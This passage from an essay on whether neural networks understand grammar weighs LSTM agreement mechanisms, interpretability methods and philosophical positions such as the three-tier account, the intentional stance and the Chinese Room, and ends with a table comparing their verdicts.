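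For the conceptual tier, a feature should respond to the right inputs, reach its highest values only for them, and help cause the model's outputs. When researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

The number units pass the causal test, since removing one of them changes the verb in the expected sentences. Specificity is less certain for the English network, because the subject was always the first noun in the templates. The Italian network gives better evidence, because its unit 815 switched to the second subject in successive clauses. That unit therefore does more than record the first noun, and there is a good case for placing it in the conceptual tier. However, the concept is thin, because it is only grammatical number, and "scissors" is grammatically plural even when there is only one pair.

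The second tier includes fixed facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and changing ones, such as the position in a board game. Like the Othello model, a network that reads a sentence receives only a sequence and has to work out a structure that the sequence doesn't show. But the Othello model tracked 64 squares at once, and Beckmann and Queloz stress that it used them together as a system. The LSTM's number units track only whether one noun is singular or plural, and they can't store the number of a second noun in a nested clause.

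Their example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle. Turning 55 steps and then 71 more around a circle of 113 steps ends at step 13, with no separate calculation of the remainder. The network did this at five different speeds at once, and only the correct answer scored highly at all of them.

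Beckmann and Queloz do not count every general-purpose circuit as principled. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it, so if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text, the model can continue a later "Michael" with "Jordan". The mechanism works for any pair of words, including random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz say it does not embody a principle that connects facts.

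The number circuit falls somewhere between an induction head and the addition circuit. It carries something forward from an earlier word, whatever the word is, as an induction head does, but it also connects many facts about English, such as that "boys" goes with "greet" and "cars" goes with "stop". However, the addition circuit works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers, while the number circuit supplies the wrong grammatical number to the inner verb of a long nested clause. It implements the principle "carry one subject's number to its verb" well, but only partly implements the broader principle that every verb agrees with its own subject. If the narrower principle counts, the circuit reaches the third tier. Whether it counts depends on what we take the target to be, which the experiments can't settle.

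The counters raise a separate problem for the third tier. Nanda and colleagues' network learned the general method only when training penalised large weights, and Beckmann and Queloz treat this penalty as a pursuit of simplicity that helps to justify the result. But the same kind of penalty led LSTMs away from the exact counter for $a^nb^n$, which needs large weights. The penalty favours a general rule only if the network can implement that rule with small weights, so small weights alone aren't a sign of principled understanding.

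### Good circuits and crude ones in the same network

Finding a sophisticated circuit does not establish that the model relies on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as a "motley mix of mechanisms", some far more sophisticated than others, that work in parallel with little central control and jointly produce the output. For example, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible and can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid one that apples are fruits.

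Merullo and colleagues found more systematic evidence of such a mix. When they removed the weights that matter only for a few particular inputs, the models became worse at reciting memorized passages and at answering factual questions without a text to consult, but largely kept their ability to reason logically.

The LSTM's short-range and long-range units, which can favour different verb forms in the same sentence, are a simple example of the same mix of methods. Beckmann and Queloz attribute the mix in transformers partly to their enormous capacity, which leaves them little need to save capacity. But the English LSTM developed two methods for one task with only 1,300 units, so such a mix can arise without great capacity.

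This invites the objection that a model doesn't understand a rule if a cruder process can overrule the circuit for it, and that at most one part of the model understands. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people also use shortcuts, so reliance on them can't by itself rule out understanding. But they concede that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a more unified explanation. They conclude that a model may have real understanding without deserving the trust we would place in a person who had it.

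Their conclusion fits the LSTM well. Its two groups of units add their contributions to the verbs' scores, and no further process checks which group's contribution is correct. It is fair to say that the network has a mechanism for tracking the subject's number, but misleading to say without qualification that it chooses its verbs by tracking that number.

### Tying internal findings to behaviour

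Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more sceptical of evidence from inside a model. They argue that such evidence is too fragile to support conclusions about a model's mind unless researchers tie it to the model's behaviour in many different settings. They write about beliefs, desires and intentions in transformers, so applying their argument to grammar in LSTMs extends it.

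Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the case, without believing it. We can tell the two apart by varying the evidence and the stakes and watching what the person does, since changing the stakes alone doesn't change a belief but may change what someone accepts. A probe that separates sentences labelled "true" from sentences labelled "false" would work equally well for belief and acceptance. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

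The 2018 probe for the scope of negation might have been detecting little more than the presence of a negative word. Later behavioural evidence ruled out simple collocation. Jumelet and colleagues trained networks without combinations such as "not … any", and these networks still did better than chance. A network that had learned only such combinations should have done no better than chance. Friedman and Duede would call this a *severe test*, meaning one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

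A change of setting can also expose a limit in an internal finding. For example, the circuit that Yao and colleagues assembled in Pythia failed when an adverb came just before the verb. On this view, there is good evidence that the LSTM handles agreement across an intervening phrase in the kinds of sentence researchers tried. The claim that its units track subjects, and not just first nouns, still needs to be tested on sentences where the subject is not the first noun.

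The LSTM's failure on nested clauses is the best reply to Friedman and Duede, because researchers predicted it from the mechanism. But the failure was not a severe test of the researchers' explanation, since transformers fail in the same way. The explanation is convincing because of the recordings of unit 815.

Friedman and Duede can accept most of this. They think internal research is worth doing but should play a smaller role, with behaviour supplying the hypotheses. Research on agreement did begin with behaviour. They are less convincing when they suggest that many questions need no internal evidence at all. One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues, who found that language models' stated opinions and choices shifted after the models had read documents or taken part in debates. This is useful to know whether or not models have beliefs. But Friedman and Duede admit that behaviour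 in one setting may not carry over to another, and they regard limiting conclusions to the setting tested as proper caution. We can go beyond such limited conclusions with the leaky counter, because we can predict its first failure exactly from the value of the forget gate.

### Understanding as a useful attribution

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a fact about whether a network really understands. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that we can't observe other people's mental states either. We attribute them because this lets us predict what people will do while ignoring a great deal of biology. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume she wants to catch the bus and expect her to wave to the driver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. According to van Dijk and colleagues,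 attributing mental states to a language model can be justified in the same way. It isn't always justified, because physical models are more useful than mental ones for some tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars.

They have chatbots in mind, but the idea applies to an LSTM. "The network took the subject to be plural" is a short and useful explanation of why it preferred "suggest" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". It also yields a testable prediction, that the network would later expect "they" instead of "it". The same attitude misleads us about long nested clauses. If we credit the network with understanding agreement, we expect it to prefer "watches" after "The boys that the farmer near the fathers", but the mechanism gives us good reason to expect "watch". By contrast, attributing understanding to Block's table would work perfectly up to the table's length limit, so the pragmatic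 view agrees with the ability-based account there.

The pragmatic view makes understanding depend on who is asking, which may seem absurd because the network is the same for everyone. A casual user gains a lot from treating it as if it understood, while a researcher who can calculate the values of its gates gains little. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that communities have different aims. Scientists want explanations that have wide scope and cohere with their other theories, so they may have good reason not to attribute mental states to a model even when its users have good reason to do so. This is a sensible defence of a way of talking, but it leaves open whether the network understands agreement, which the pragmatic view does not address.

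The claim that behaviour is our only evidence also fits people better than LSTMs. Researchers can read every unit of the English network, change one and get a different verb. Van Dijk and colleagues accept this kind of research but place it at a separate level of explanation. The levels are less separate here, because a user who knows about the number units can predict which sentences the network is likely to get wrong. By a pragmatic standard, that makes this knowledge relevant to what we should attribute to the network.

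### Form without meaning

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is an argument against both the behavioural and the representational criterion. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and writes suitable replies to Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he does not. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is never enough for understanding. If he is right, well-organised internal states would not show that a network understands, because they too are only symbols handled according to rules.

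Many critics have replied that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word of Chinese. The framework of Chen and colleagues allows for the critics' view, since it doesn't require a system's understanding to reside in any one part.

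Van Dijk and colleagues object that people who use Searle's argument seldom explain what real understanding is. If a Chinese speaker took the man's place, nobody outside the room would notice. This is true, but Searle can agree, because his point was that the man and the Chinese speaker differ in a way that outward behaviour does not reveal.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller appealed to the Chinese Room in a 2020 paper about language models. They distinguished the form of language from its meaning, which involves things outside language, including what speakers intend to communicate. They argued that a model trained only on text does not learn meaning, because it has access only to form. The best reply is that text may preserve more information about the world than one would think. Van Dijk and colleagues cite work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that language models' internal arrangement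 of colours corresponds to human colour perception, although the models received no visual input.

Neither argument has much force against the claim that a network understands agreement. Suppose that the person in the room speaks only Chinese, which has no subject–verb agreement, and that the book is about English verbs. It sorts nouns into two classes by their shape, explains how to find the noun that the verb agrees with, and pairs each class with a verb form. With practice she chooses the right form every time. She doesn't know what "boys" means, or that nouns in one of the classes usually refer to more than one thing. But she has mastered the regularity, which is nearly all there is to understand about agreement. It is all there is to understand about $a^nb^n$, since those strings have no meaning.

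Meaning does affect agreement in marginal cases. "Ten dollars is a fair price" has a singular verb because the speaker is thinking of one sum. British speakers can say "the committee are arguing" when they are thinking of the individual members. A network might learn where such verbs tend to occur, but the choice depends on how the speaker sees the situation, which Bender and Koller think is missing from text.

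The leading theories of negative polarity items (NPIs) explain where words like "any" can occur in terms of what a sentence entails, and entailment seems to be a matter of meaning. A network with no access to meaning can learn which contexts allow "any" but not what those contexts have in common. This would be a real gap in its understanding of NPIs, whereas not knowing what "boys" means would matter less for understanding agreement.

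However, logicians can derive entailments by rules that depend only on the form of sentences, and the book in Searle's room could include a rule for getting from "Every student left" to "Every tall student left". Beckmann and Queloz mention a philosophical tradition on which understanding a concept consists largely in mastering its connections to other concepts. On that view, a network that reliably drew such inferences would have grasped part of the meaning of "every". Searle would say that it had only learned more rules. No experiment on a network will resolve this disagreement, because it is about what meaning is. Experiments could test whether the LSTMs drew such inferences at all, but the studies of NPIs left that question open.

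### Comparing the verdicts

A "yes" in the table below allows for occasional errors. Several entries apply a position to a case that the position's supporters have not discussed.

| Position | Complete table of verb forms | Trained counter for $a^nb^n$ | Agreement past a phrase | NPIs after a negation | Inner verb of a long nested clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | Yes, up to its length limit | Yes, up to some length | Yes | Yes, over short distances | No |
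| Model-based | No, if sentences must share states | Yes, for an approximate count | Yes | Partly, as states separate licensing contexts | No |
| Three tiers | None | Principled, if an approximate rule counts | Conceptual, or principled for a narrower rule | Conceptual at most | None for the inner subject |
| Behaviour first | Behaviour gives no grounds to deny it | Yes, for the lengths tested | Yes, in the settings tested | More than collocation, but scope is uncertain | No |
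| Pragmatic | Useful to attribute | Useful for short strings | Useful to attribute | Useful over short distances | Misleading to attribute |
| Form without meaning | Has the form only | No meaning to miss | Little to object to | Lacks the basis of the rule | No, since even the form is wrong |
| **Source of disagreement** | Definition of understanding | Choice of target | Very little | Definition of meaning, and missing evidence | None |

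Researchers could collect the missing evidence about NPIs from current transformers. Tang removed a direction from models' internal states, which weakened the effect of negation on "any". Researchers could make the same change and test whether the models still infer "She hasn't eaten chocolate cookies" from "She hasn't eaten cookies". If the change weakened both the inference and the preference for "any", and removing a random direction affected neither, that would be good evidence that the models connect "any" with entailment and have not just learned a class of contexts, though it would not change Searle's conclusion about the models.
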